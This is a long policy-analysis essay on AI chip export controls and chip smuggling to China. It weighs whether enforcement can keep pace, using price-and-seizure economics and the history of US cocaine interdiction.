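# Can Interdiction Keep Pace with Demand for Smuggled AI Chips?

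## AI chips, the export controls on them, and three meanings of success

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met part of the demand that legal sales no longer meet. Researchers' estimates of the number smuggled range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand a year. Whether enforcement can keep pace with smuggling depends on what the goods are, what the law forbids, and what counts as keeping pace.

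### The chip and the server

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An accelerator does many thousands at once, with very fast memory in the same package to supply the numbers quickly enough.

AI chips are usually sold, and smuggled, in servers that each contain eight chips wired together to exchange data at high speed. A B300 server holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, the successor to the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. A server of this class is about 90 centimetres deep, 48 centimetres wide and 45 centimetres high. It weighs around 140 kilograms and draws about 14 kilowatts. In the United States it costs roughly half a million dollars, or about $3,500 a kilogram.

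A large AI developer needs far more than one server. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, which works out to 57 days. The same job would have taken 40 years on a single eight-chip server. V3 drew attention for how little computing it needed, whereas Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama model that year. Serving a finished model to customers requires additional chips.

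A smuggler who supplies a serious developer has to move hundreds of servers. A cluster of 2,048 chips fills 256 servers, which would cost nearly $130 million at B300 prices. An order of that size is hard to hide from a seller who looks into it. But the servers weigh about 36 tonnes in total, well within the payload of one large cargo aircraft.

### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, sets performance limits for chips. Anyone who wants to send a chip above those limits to China must apply to BIS for a licence. For most of the period, BIS has reviewed these applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban.

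The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October. The original controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement that BIS restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

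Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 exports too, by requiring a licence for them. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.

The larger relaxation came at the end of that year. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy some stronger chips, chiefly the H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that stay under two limits:

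- The chip's "total processing performance" must be below 21,000. This figure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000.
- Its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's delivers 4,800 and the B300's 8,000.

Shipments to China are subject to heavy conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips also incur a 25 percent tariff when they pass through the United States for testing.

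Export approvals have led to few deliveries. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Yet in July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but later stopped shipping without giving a reason. Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to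 China* (2026).

The January rule is still in force as of December 2026. The presumption of denial covers every chip above either limit, including the B300 and closely related chips. It also covers H200s shipped to China from a third country, because the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. A smuggler who buys H200s in Singapore and flies them to Shenzhen breaks the law, even though Nvidia could have applied to ship identical chips from California. Still, a Chinese company with some prospect of buying H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them, so demand for smuggled chips is now likely to be strongest for Blackwell machines.

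In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sellers could therefore ship to genuine customers in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence until late 2026. On 19 November 2026 a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. It restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies and required licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS justified the licence requirement by the risk of diversion, which happens when someone sends lawfully sold goods on to a buyer or country that may not have them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues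 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How a server reaches China, and who can stop it

An invented case shows the basic smuggling method as it worked before November 2026. A developer in Shenzhen wants twenty B300 servers, which hold 160 chips in total and would cost about $10 million in the United States. It pays a broker who controls a small company in Malaysia with a website, a bank account and a lease on some data-centre space. This front company, which buys goods in its own name for a hidden buyer, orders the servers from a distributor and declares that they will run near Kuala Lumpur.

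The distributor ships the machines, and the paperwork up to this point gives their true destination. Workers in a Malaysian warehouse then peel off the labels, repack the machines and write a new invoice for an unremarkable product, such as the "adapters" listed by a network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025. An ordinary freight firm, which may know nothing about the contents, flies the three tonnes of cargo to Hong Kong or trucks it overland. Moving goods through a third country, often to hide their destination, is called transshipment.

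Real smuggling schemes vary a good deal. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the smuggling path into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port and transshipment, and identifies 11 tactics that smugglers could use along it. Harithas concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because smugglers can combine tactics, which makes them harder to spot. This conclusion is based on the opportunities open to smugglers, not on a count of shipments.

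Several parties could have stopped the twenty servers.

| Point on the path | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Nvidia, server makers, distributors, BIS | Check that the buyer is real; refuse the order or the licence |
| Export | Customs officers in the country of dispatch | Hold cargo and compare it with its papers |
| Transit | Malaysian authorities, freight firms, BIS officers abroad | Inspect outgoing goods; visit the declared site |
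| After delivery | US prosecutors, BIS | Charge the people involved; fine or blacklist companies |

The sale is the most promising of these, because there are few sellers, the orders are large, and a false buyer has to lie about things that a seller can check. Twenty B300 servers need about 280 kilowatts of power and matching cooling, which no rented office can provide. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 lists a data centre's lack of such capacity as a warning sign. However, the seller has to turn away an order that would earn it money.

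American customs officers may never have a chance to check the chips at export, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and much server assembly also takes place outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so American law still applies to the chips even where no American inspector is present.

Stopping chips in transit depends heavily on the government of the country they are passing through, which has its own priorities and may never have agreed to stop such shipments. BIS can ask to inspect the machines at their declared address, which is called an end-use check. One California company whose owners now face charges failed such a check in Singapore. Harithas proposes adding certified distributors and approved carriers, and requiring carriers to report any shipment that doesn't arrive on time, so that BIS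 could send inspectors where something had already gone wrong.

Very little can bring the servers back once they are running in Shenzhen. Tang and Tran describe American leverage inside China as inherently limited. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a Blackwell chip is operating in, but the company cannot use it to switch the chip off. Prototypes of such location checks are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which would still help investigators learn that a server had left Malaysia. BIS can bring civil cases and the Justice Department criminal ones, but these punishments are useful mostly for preventing later shipments.

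Interdiction here means enforcement that stops goods from reaching a forbidden buyer, whether by seizing them, blocking the sale or breaking up the network that moves them. A prosecution after delivery counts only to the extent that it prevents later deliveries.

Interdiction can lead to displacement or replacement. Displacement occurs when smuggling moves to another route, place or method after enforcement hits the first. For example, if Malaysian customs officers start opening crates, the broker might set up the same business in another country. Replacement occurs when new or surviving smugglers take over a broken network's trade. If the police arrest the broker, a former partner might start taking the Shenzhen developer's orders. Governments can counter displacement by covering more routes at once, as BIS did when it named five countries in a single rule. Wider coverage does little about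 replacement, which depends on how many other people have the contacts, capital and nerve to take over.

Displacement can also occur between smuggling and other ways of getting computing power. Tang and Tran call remote rental a path of least resistance for Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips. They warn that if governments tighten access to rented machines, some of that demand may move to physical hardware and increase demand for smuggled chips.

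### Three standards for keeping pace

Tang and Tran also point out that Washington has never settled whether the controls are meant to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Without an agreed goal, there is no agreed test of whether enforcement is succeeding. At least three tests are in use, and enforcement can pass one and fail another on the same facts.

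The strictest meaning of success is closure, in which almost no chips get through. The argument for this standard is that one large leak could equip a capable developer. If 2,048 older chips were enough to train V3, a few hundred smuggled servers could be enough for such a developer, and a system that stopped nine shipments in ten might still let that many through. Closure is also the hardest standard to verify, because finding no smuggling may only mean that it went undetected.

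A looser standard is that some chips get through, but too few to matter, even as supply and demand grow. This becomes harder to meet as smuggling attempts increase. If smugglers try to move 100,000 chips in a year and enforcement stops 20 percent, 80,000 arrive. If attempts then double every year, enforcement must stop 60 percent in the second year and 80 percent in the third to hold arrivals at 80,000. Counting chips understates the task because each generation is faster, so analysts often add up different models in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one H100.

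Whether smuggled chips are "too few to matter" also depends on what they are compared with. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If those sales went through, smuggled chips would make up a smaller share of China's computing power even if no more were seized. If Beijing keeps the H200s out, the same number of smuggled chips would be a larger share. The share can also mislead when the smuggled chips are Blackwells, which no Chinese company can lawfully import without a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse.

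The third standard is cost. Enforcement succeeds, even if smuggled chips get through, when buyers pay much more for them and wait longer. A developer with a fixed hardware budget gets half as many servers if the price doubles, and one that waits nine months for delivery trains its next model later than its competitors. Enforcement can meet this standard even while smugglers prosper. It fails if buyers have enough money or state support to pay the premium and order the same number of chips.

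Judging closure or quantity requires an estimate of how many chips reach China, including those in shipments nobody caught. Cost can be judged from black-market prices and delivery times, which reporters can collect from traders. Governments publish arrest and seizure figures most readily, but these can't establish success by any of the three standards. A year of record seizures may mean that inspectors have improved or that more chips were smuggled.

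## How seizures and arrests change the price of smuggled goods

A smuggler who loses a shipment to customs has still paid for it, and one who risks prison wants extra money for it. Smugglers add both costs to the price of the goods that get through, so enforcement can make a smuggled good more expensive even when it falls far short of stopping the trade. The drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman built a theory of illegal markets on this idea in "Risks and Prices" (1986). In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), Caulkins and Reuter write that, in the theory's simplest form, enforcement acts almost like a tax. They compare a dealer's pay for risk with the higher wages of miners and deep-sea divers.

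### What a smuggler has to charge

The price depends on four costs and risks, each measured per unit of goods:

- c is what the smuggler pays for the goods.
- t is the cost of transport and bribes.
- r is pay for personal risk, mainly prison and violence.
- s is the seizure rate, the share of goods that enforcement physically stops before they reach the buyer.

For each unit sent, the smuggler spends c + t + r and has a 1 − s chance of selling it at the delivered price, p. Competition among smugglers pushes p down until their income just covers their spending, so that p(1 − s) = c + t + r. Dividing both sides by 1 − s gives:

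p = (c + t + r) / (1 − s)

In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) derive an expression of the same form, in which r is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The expression divides by 1 − s because sales of the goods that arrive must also cover the cost of those that don't. Caulkins and Reuter note that if police seize a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume.

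Seizures affect the prices of cheap and expensive goods differently, as two examples with invented numbers show. In the first, a drug costs the smuggler 5, and transport, bribes and pay for risk add 15. If 20 percent of shipments are seized, the drug must sell at the border for 20 / 0.8, or 25, to cover the losses. At a seizure rate of 40 percent, it must sell for 33. Wholesalers and street dealers then resell it several times, and at the lower seizure rate users pay 150. If the dealers add the same sum at the higher rate, the street price rises by about 8, or about 6 percent.

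The second good is a machine that costs 100, plus 20 for transport and risk. It sells for 150 when inspectors stop 20 percent of machines and for 200 when they stop 40 percent. The border price rises by a third for both goods, but the machine goes straight to its user, who pays the whole increase.

| Seizure rate | Drug at the border | Drug on the street | Machine on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 145 | 120 |
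| 20% | 25 | 150 | 150 |
| 40% | 33 | 158 | 200 |
| 60% | 50 | 175 | 300 |
| 80% | 100 | 225 | 600 |

In the table, the price of the machine rises faster at higher seizure rates. Raising the seizure rate from zero to 20 percent adds 30 to the price, and raising it from 60 to 80 percent adds 300.

Arrests raise the price by raising r, and the cheap good's price rises by a larger percentage. Suppose longer sentences lead smugglers to demand an extra 10 per unit, with seizures at 20 percent. The drug's border price rises by half, from 25 to 37.5, while the machine's rises about 8 percent, from 150 to 162.5. A smuggler who moves large volumes can also spread the payment for risk over more units. In a hypothetical case from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms, which adds $10,000 to the price of each kilogram. A street dealer wants only $50,000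 but sells half a kilogram a year, which adds $100,000 per kilogram.

Illegal suppliers charge a large premium for risk only where prison is a real prospect. *A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins 2026) reports on a workshop of experts on nine kinds of illegal market. The experts thought that compensation for risk explained the high prices charged by money launderers and people smugglers. They thought this theory fitted illegal fishing and wildlife trafficking less well, where suppliers are less likely to go to prison.

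When a seller refuses a sale, the smuggler keeps the money but loses time, and perhaps has to pay to set up another front company. A refusal therefore raises t but, unlike a seizure, leaves s unchanged. Refusals can stop a trade if every seller refuses, but if only one in five does, the smuggler's costs rise much less than when customs officers seize one paid-for machine in five.

### How much a smuggler can afford to lose

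The same formula gives the break-even loss rate, the share of shipments a smuggler can lose before the trade stops being profitable, as 1 − (c + t + r) / p. Outsiders seldom know the costs of transport (t) or risk (r), but they can often find out what the goods cost (c) and what they sell for (p). Since t and r can't be negative, the break-even rate is at most 1 − c/p.

Smuggling a machine bought for 100 and sold for 200 therefore stops being profitable at a loss rate of at most 50 percent. That ceiling counts only the purchase price, and including the 20 for transport and risk lowers the break-even rate to 40 percent. For the drug, bought for 5 and sold at the border for 25, the ceiling is 80 percent but the break-even rate is only 20 percent. The ceiling is a useful guide only when the goods themselves make up most of the smuggler's costs.

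Losses above the break-even rate don't necessarily end the trade, because the smugglers who remain can charge more. At a price of 300, the machine smuggler can lose 60 percent of the machines and still break even. Smuggling ends only when the price needed to cover the losses is more than any buyer will pay. If the most any buyer will pay is 400, inspectors have to stop 70 percent of the machines.

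### From the border to the final buyer

The 6 percent rise in the drug's street price rested on an assumption that researchers have debated for decades. In what Jonathan Caulkins has called the additive model, dealers treat the border price as the cost of a raw material and pass on any increase as a fixed sum. The alternative is what he calls the multiplicative model, where a given percentage rise at the border produces a similar percentage rise at every later stage.

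Caulkins and Reuter compare the additive and multiplicative models using heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at import and $500,000 on the street. If better interdiction raises the import price by half, to $75,000, the street price rises to about $525,000 in the additive model, or slightly more once later losses are counted, and to $750,000 in the multiplicative model. The argument for the multiplicative model is that many of a dealer's costs depend on the value of the stock, above all the risk that employees or rivals will steal it.

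Kilogram and retail prices for cocaine in America moved together in the 1980s and early 1990s, as the multiplicative model predicts. But prices were falling for most of that time, and the same causes may have lowered both. Desimone (2006) tested the two models in *The Relationship Between Illegal Drug Prices*, using marijuana and cocaine prices from American cities between 1985 and 2000. The data strongly favoured a fixed sum, at least for the last step from retail seller to user. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open and suggest that the truth may lie between the two models. The choice of model makes little difference for a machine that passes through few hands after the border.

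### What buyers do when the price rises

A higher price reduces deliveries only if buyers respond to it. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, meaning that buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

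Suppose smugglers deliver 1,000 of the invented machines a year at 150 each, and the seizure rate then goes from 20 to 40 percent. The price rises to 200, and the outcome depends on the elasticity:

| | Delivered | Total paid by buyers | Shipped | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 150,000 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Elasticity −0.5 | 866 | 173,000 | 1,443 | 577 |
| Elasticity −1 | 750 | 150,000 | 1,250 | 500 |
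| Elasticity −2 | 563 | 113,000 | 938 | 375 |

When demand is inelastic, deliveries fall by 13 percent, but smugglers buy and ship more machines than before to replace the lost ones. Becker and colleagues reach the same result in general terms, finding that tougher enforcement draws resources into smuggling when demand is inelastic and drives them out when it is elastic. Seizures rise in all three cases, even where smugglers ship less.

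The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) gives the example of a user who spends their entire income on crack cocaine. If the price rises by 1 percent, that person buys about 1 percent less, which is a price elasticity of −1. An AI developer with a fixed hardware budget is in the same position. The elasticity may be closer to 0 for a developer with state support and well below −1 for one that can easily rent computing power.

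Estimates for drugs are rough. Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand at about −0.5. Several studies in the National Research Council's survey found that the number of cocaine users had an elasticity between −0.41 and −1. But in one analysis of emergency-room visits, the economist Michael Grossman's estimate for cocaine went from −0.13 to −1.73 when he changed how he allowed for trends over time. Buyers seem to respond more to a lasting price rise than to a brief one. In a study of people under arrest, the long-run response was about twice the short-run one.

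If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the 6 percent rise in the drug's street price cuts consumption by less than 3 percent. The same change in the seizure rate cuts purchases of the machine by 13 percent.

### Why high prices bring in new smugglers

A price increase that only offsets higher losses and risks gives nobody a new reason to start smuggling. But people differ in how much they fear prison and in what else they could earn, so a price that is barely enough for one smuggler may seem generous to another. Becker and colleagues point out that smugglers who escape arrest also gain when penalties rise, because they receive the higher market price without being punished.

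In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a group of dealers face a 50 percent chance of a prison term that each would accept only for $500,000, so each charges an extra $250,000. Half of them then go to prison having earned only half of what they would have required, while the rest keep the money and stay free. Potential recruits see only the dealers who stayed free.

When the police break up a network, the price may also rise temporarily above what the remaining smugglers need to cover their costs. The higher price attracts newcomers and encourages the survivors to ship more. The experts at Caulkins's workshop agreed that in all or almost all of their markets, suppliers could expand quickly after enforcement removed others. This expansion is the replacement problem in economic terms, and it pulls the price back towards the level given by the formula.

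### Whether tougher enforcement has raised drug prices

In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the studies that tested whether more enforcement raises prices, as it should if enforcement works like a tax. They concluded that prohibition itself keeps drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market. But they found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further, even at the level of the trade that police are targeting. They also found a modest amount of weak evidence against such an effect.

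*The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement* (Yuan and Caulkins, 1998) used federal records beginning in 1977 to test whether US enforcement in past months helped predict cocaine and heroin prices. It found that the number of seizures did help, but found no sign that more enforcement led to higher prices. Kuziemko and Levitt reported a result more favourable to enforcement. They estimated that tougher imprisonment between 1985 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by 5 to 15 percent. The National Research Council put the cost of the extra prison places at about $6 billion a year.

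These results don't prove that the tax-like effect is absent. Pollack and Reuter had few studies to review, and those studies measured enforcement and prices in many different ways. Seizures also rise with the amount of drugs in circulation, which would hide any effect on price. Mejia (2014), in *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, stresses that researchers rarely observe a change in enforcement that is unrelated to market conditions. Still, Paoli and Reuter (2026), in *The policy construction of illegal markets*, again find little sign that further action against supply reduces drug use.

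Several explanations could reconcile the theory with the evidence. Smugglers adapt, so a bigger enforcement budget may not raise the seizure rate for long. Mejia cites, for example, coca growers who spray molasses on their plants to keep out herbicide. In *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor even model a market in which tougher enforcement can make drugs cheaper, because violent dealers impose costs on the others.

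A smuggler's risk depends on the amount of enforcement per unit smuggled, so it can fall when trade grows faster than enforcement. If trade grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half, even though officers are making many more arrests.

Most of the studies also cover drugs with large, established markets. Pollack and Reuter think enforcement may have more effect on a new market, where buyers and sellers are still looking for each other. They can't demonstrate this, because a market that never formed has no prices to study.

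### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats smugglers as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average results. A large operator with many shipments on the move can be nearly risk-neutral. A smuggler whose whole capital is in a single crate of machines may want a much higher price, or may quit at a loss rate well below break-even. Drug dealers, by contrast, can charge too little for the risks they take, because, as Caulkins and Reuter note, people misjudge probabilities and give too little weight to distant punishments. Drug-dealing businesses also almost never run at a cash loss, so a dealer who charges too little for the risk of prison can carry on for years.

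Free entry is the other weak assumption. High-level smuggling takes contacts and know-how, which people mostly gain by working for someone already in the business. A young trade with few experienced smugglers therefore produces few new ones. Arresting an experienced smuggler in such a trade can create a shortage, whereas in a mature drug market the remaining dealers order more from their suppliers.

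During a shortage, the price rises above the formula, and smugglers who still have a working route collect the difference. This scarcity profit comes on top of compensation for risk and lost goods, and it can appear without any change in enforcement if demand suddenly grows. Suppose the invented machine is selling for 300. That price could mean that inspectors are stopping 60 percent of shipments and smugglers are only covering their costs, or that inspectors are stopping just 20 percent and smugglers are making an average profit of 120 on every machine they send. Scarcity profits should attract new smugglers, and the price should fall as they find routes of their own. If smugglers are only covering their costs, the price should stay high for as long as inspectors keep up the pressure.

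## Cocaine bound for the United States

The American campaign against cocaine is one of the longest and best-studied attempts to stop a smuggled good. US agencies have pursued cocaine shipments at sea, in the air and at land borders since the 1970s, and researchers have measured the results since the 1980s. Seizures have grown greatly in that time, but cocaine has become much cheaper.

### Seizures, production and prices since 1981

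The campaign expanded quickly in the 1980s. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, reports that civilian agencies' yearly spending on interdiction rose from $263 million in 1981 to $605 million in 1986. The Defense Department's spending rose from $1 million to $196 million. Cocaine seizures grew faster than the civilian budgets, from less than 2 tonnes in 1981 to more than 25 tonnes in 1985. By official estimates, imports rose by 150 percent over the same period, so the share seized must have grown about fivefold.

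A higher seizure rate should have made cocaine more expensive, but its import price fell sharply. One possible explanation, which Reuter and colleagues model separately, is that smugglers get caught less often as they gain experience. Costs then fall as the whole trade becomes more experienced, so more cocaine can arrive at a lower price even while seizures are rising.

The main American price data come from undercover purchases by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Analysts divide what the agent paid by the weight of pure cocaine, because a dealer can raise the real price by diluting the drug. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999), this price fell by a factor of about six between 1983 and 1990 and then became fairly stable. For purchases of up to 2 grams, a series that the White House drug policy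 office published in 2004 shows an inflation-adjusted fall from about $545 per pure gram in 1981 to about $107 in 2003.

The price of cocaine rose by about three-quarters between early 2007 and late 2009, from roughly $99 per pure gram to $174, according to DEA data. Mexico's government had sent soldiers against traffickers, but Colombian production was also falling and more cocaine was going to Europe, so the effect of enforcement can't be determined from prices alone.

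Production has since reached new records. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that illegal laboratories worldwide made 4,100 tonnes of cocaine in 2024 (range 3,800 to 4,700). UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* shows that this is more than four times the 2014 figure. Farmers grew coca, the plant used to make cocaine, on 385,100 hectares, almost triple the area ten years earlier.

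Seizures also hit a record in 2024. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* puts their long-term growth at about 14 percent a year. Production's fourfold growth in ten years is about 15 percent a year, so the two have grown at nearly the same rate. Their correlation from 2005 to 2024 is 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

### How half the cocaine can disappear without a shortage

In 2023, producers made 3,708 tonnes of cocaine and governments seized 2,275, according to UNODC figures on ReliefWeb. This suggests that governments stopped 61 percent of the world's cocaine. The true share is probably lower, because production estimates count only pure cocaine, as the Cyprus Mail's *global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026) notes for the 2024 figure, while the weight of seizures includes impurities. If seized cocaine were 80 percent pure on average, the share would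 be 49 percent. Some seizures may also be counted twice, when two agencies work on the same case and both report it.

Even a share of about half would be far above the 20 percent baseline that RAND's researchers used in the 1980s. But if production quadruples and police still seize half, users get four times as much cocaine. To hold the supply steady, police would have to seize 87.5 percent.

Where cocaine is seized also affects how much seizures raise its price. South America accounted for 64 percent of the cocaine seized in 2024, up from 40 percent in 1998, because governments have tried harder to catch it before it leaves the region. A trafficker who loses a kilogram there loses only the cost of making it and moving it that far, a small fraction of what American users would have paid. In the pricing formula, even frequent seizures add little to the final price when the goods are cheap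 to replace.

UNODC took a more favourable view in 2023, reporting that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained the total supply to some extent, according to ThePrint. The highest estimates of supply for the mid-2000s were above those for 2021, even though production reached a record in 2021. So seizures remove a great deal of cocaine that people might otherwise use. The effect is smaller than the amount seized, however, because traffickers who expect to lose half their cocaine order more of it. Reuter and colleagues concluded that interdiction had probably increased the export earnings of producers in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru.

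### A simulation of smugglers who change routes

Earlier analyses of interdiction assumed that smugglers would carry on as before when patrols increased. Reuter and colleagues built a computer model, SOAR (Simulation of Adaptive Response), to find out what happens when smugglers react.

The smugglers in SOAR have eleven routes and want to deliver a fixed quantity of drugs at the lowest total cost. They pay to replace lost drugs, boats and aircraft, to train new crews, and to compensate crews for the risk of prison. That compensation rises faster than the risk. Smugglers judge each route by the share of earlier shipments seized there, so they learn about a new patrol only by losing drugs to it. The researchers started from an interception rate of 20 percent and raised it to 50 percent on five routes, then on ten.

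| Change for cocaine | Five routes at 50% | Ten routes at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers' total costs | +38% | +70% |
| Cost of supplying the final user | about +4% | less than +10% |
| Consumption, in a second set of runs | −15% | −25% |

Seizures rose by 58 percent when five routes became more dangerous, which would have looked like a success to an agency that reported seizures. But the cost of supplying users rose much less, because smuggling costs and profits made up only about 10 percent of the retail price. Most of the rest went to people who sold cocaine inside the United States.

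In the second set of runs, consumption could respond to price. The resulting cuts of 15 and 25 percent are surprisingly large, because at a price elasticity of −0.5, cost increases of 4 and 10 percent would reduce consumption by only 2 and 5 percent. These runs therefore assume a much stronger response somewhere in the market. Many of the model's inputs were also the researchers' own judgements. But the errors would have to be large to make interdiction decisive, since even these generous results leave three-quarters of consumption in place when patrols cover ten of eleven routes.

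Interdiction worked better against marijuana. With ten routes at the higher rate, consumption fell by 60 percent. But SOAR left out American growers, who could have replaced much of the missing supply. Real smugglers had already responded to patrols off Colombia by switching to Mexican and American marijuana.

Reuter and colleagues also explain why extra equipment may not raise the interception rate. A patrol has to detect a vessel, decide whether it is suspicious and then catch it. Doubling the number of radar contacts helps little if the Coast Guard can't tell smugglers from fishermen. Only 4 percent of the vessels it boarded were carrying drugs, or about 12 percent when it had prior intelligence. Smugglers' aircraft were even harder to catch, because a plane crossing the Mexican border might unload within 30 minutes of a tip-off.

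The study appeared in January 1988. Later that year, Congress made the Defense Department the lead agency against smuggling. In *Military Drug Interdiction in the Caribbean Basin*, Mabry (1993) attributes this change to public alarm over crack cocaine and violence. Mabry writes that cocaine was still abundant and affordable five years later.

Riley (1993), in *Snow Job?*, simulated the cocaine industry in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru and similarly found that most policies could disrupt production for two or three years. In the simulation, output did not fall permanently even when governments kept destroying half the crop and seizing half the drugs.

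### The price of a 1 percent cut in consumption

By the 1990s the debate had shifted to cost-effectiveness. In another RAND study, *Controlling Cocaine*, Rydell and Everingham (1994) compared three ways of restricting supply with treating heavy users. They calculated how much each programme's budget would have to rise in the first year to reduce American cocaine consumption over 15 years by a total equal to 1 percent of one year's consumption.

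- Control in the producing countries would cost $783 million.
- Interdiction would cost $366 million.
- Enforcement inside the United States would cost $246 million.
- Treatment would cost $34 million.

In the calculation for domestic enforcement, an extra $246 million in spending costs suppliers about $750 million in lost drugs, lost property and compensation for risk. Suppliers pass this cost on to users, who were spending $37.6 billion a year on cocaine, so the price rises by 2 percent. With a price elasticity of −0.5, consumption falls by 1 percent.

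Treatment reduces cocaine consumption without changing the price. At $1,740 a person, $34 million pays for 19,500 treatments. Most people stop using cocaine while in treatment, which cuts consumption by 0.6 tonnes. The study estimates that about 13 percent then stay out of heavy use, which cuts another 2.4 tonnes over the following years. The total of 3 tonnes is 1 percent of the 300 tonnes that Americans consumed annually.

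The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reached a very different conclusion about interdiction. In *An Empirical Examination of Counterdrug Interdiction Program Effectiveness* (1997), Crane, Rivolo and Comfort used the DEA's undercover purchases to look for changes in the street price after eight major interdiction operations, most of them in or near the producing countries. To track the price, they sorted the purchases by date into batches of 100 and took the median price per pure gram in each.

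Cocaine prices had fallen along a smooth curve from 1983 to 1989, then fell more slowly. Crane and colleagues extended the old curve into the 1990s and treated it as the price without interdiction. The extended curve reached about $35 a gram, while the actual price was about $55. They attributed the whole increase, roughly 60 percent, to interdiction. With an elasticity of −0.5, that increase implies a 30 percent cut in consumption. Since interdiction cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year, each 1 percent cut cost about $30 million to $60 million, or a twelfth to a sixth of RAND's figure.

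Part of the gap arises because Crane and colleagues divided the entire budget by its entire supposed effect, whereas Rydell and Everingham estimated what additional spending would achieve. If the first patrols do the most good, the average dollar will look more effective than an additional one.

Politicians used both results. According to the National Academies, the head of the White House drug policy office cited the RAND study to Congress in 1995 as evidence for treatment, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on the IDA work in 1996 to defend interdiction budgets. The White House office asked the National Research Council, the academies' research arm, to review both studies.

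The council rejected the IDA study's estimate of cost-effectiveness. It objected most basically to the curve, because nobody knows why prices fell so quickly in the 1980s or why they stopped falling, so there is no reason to think they would have continued down to $35. At about the time the trend changed, the Colombian government was breaking up the Medellín cartel, American courts were sending many more dealers to prison, and demand was changing.

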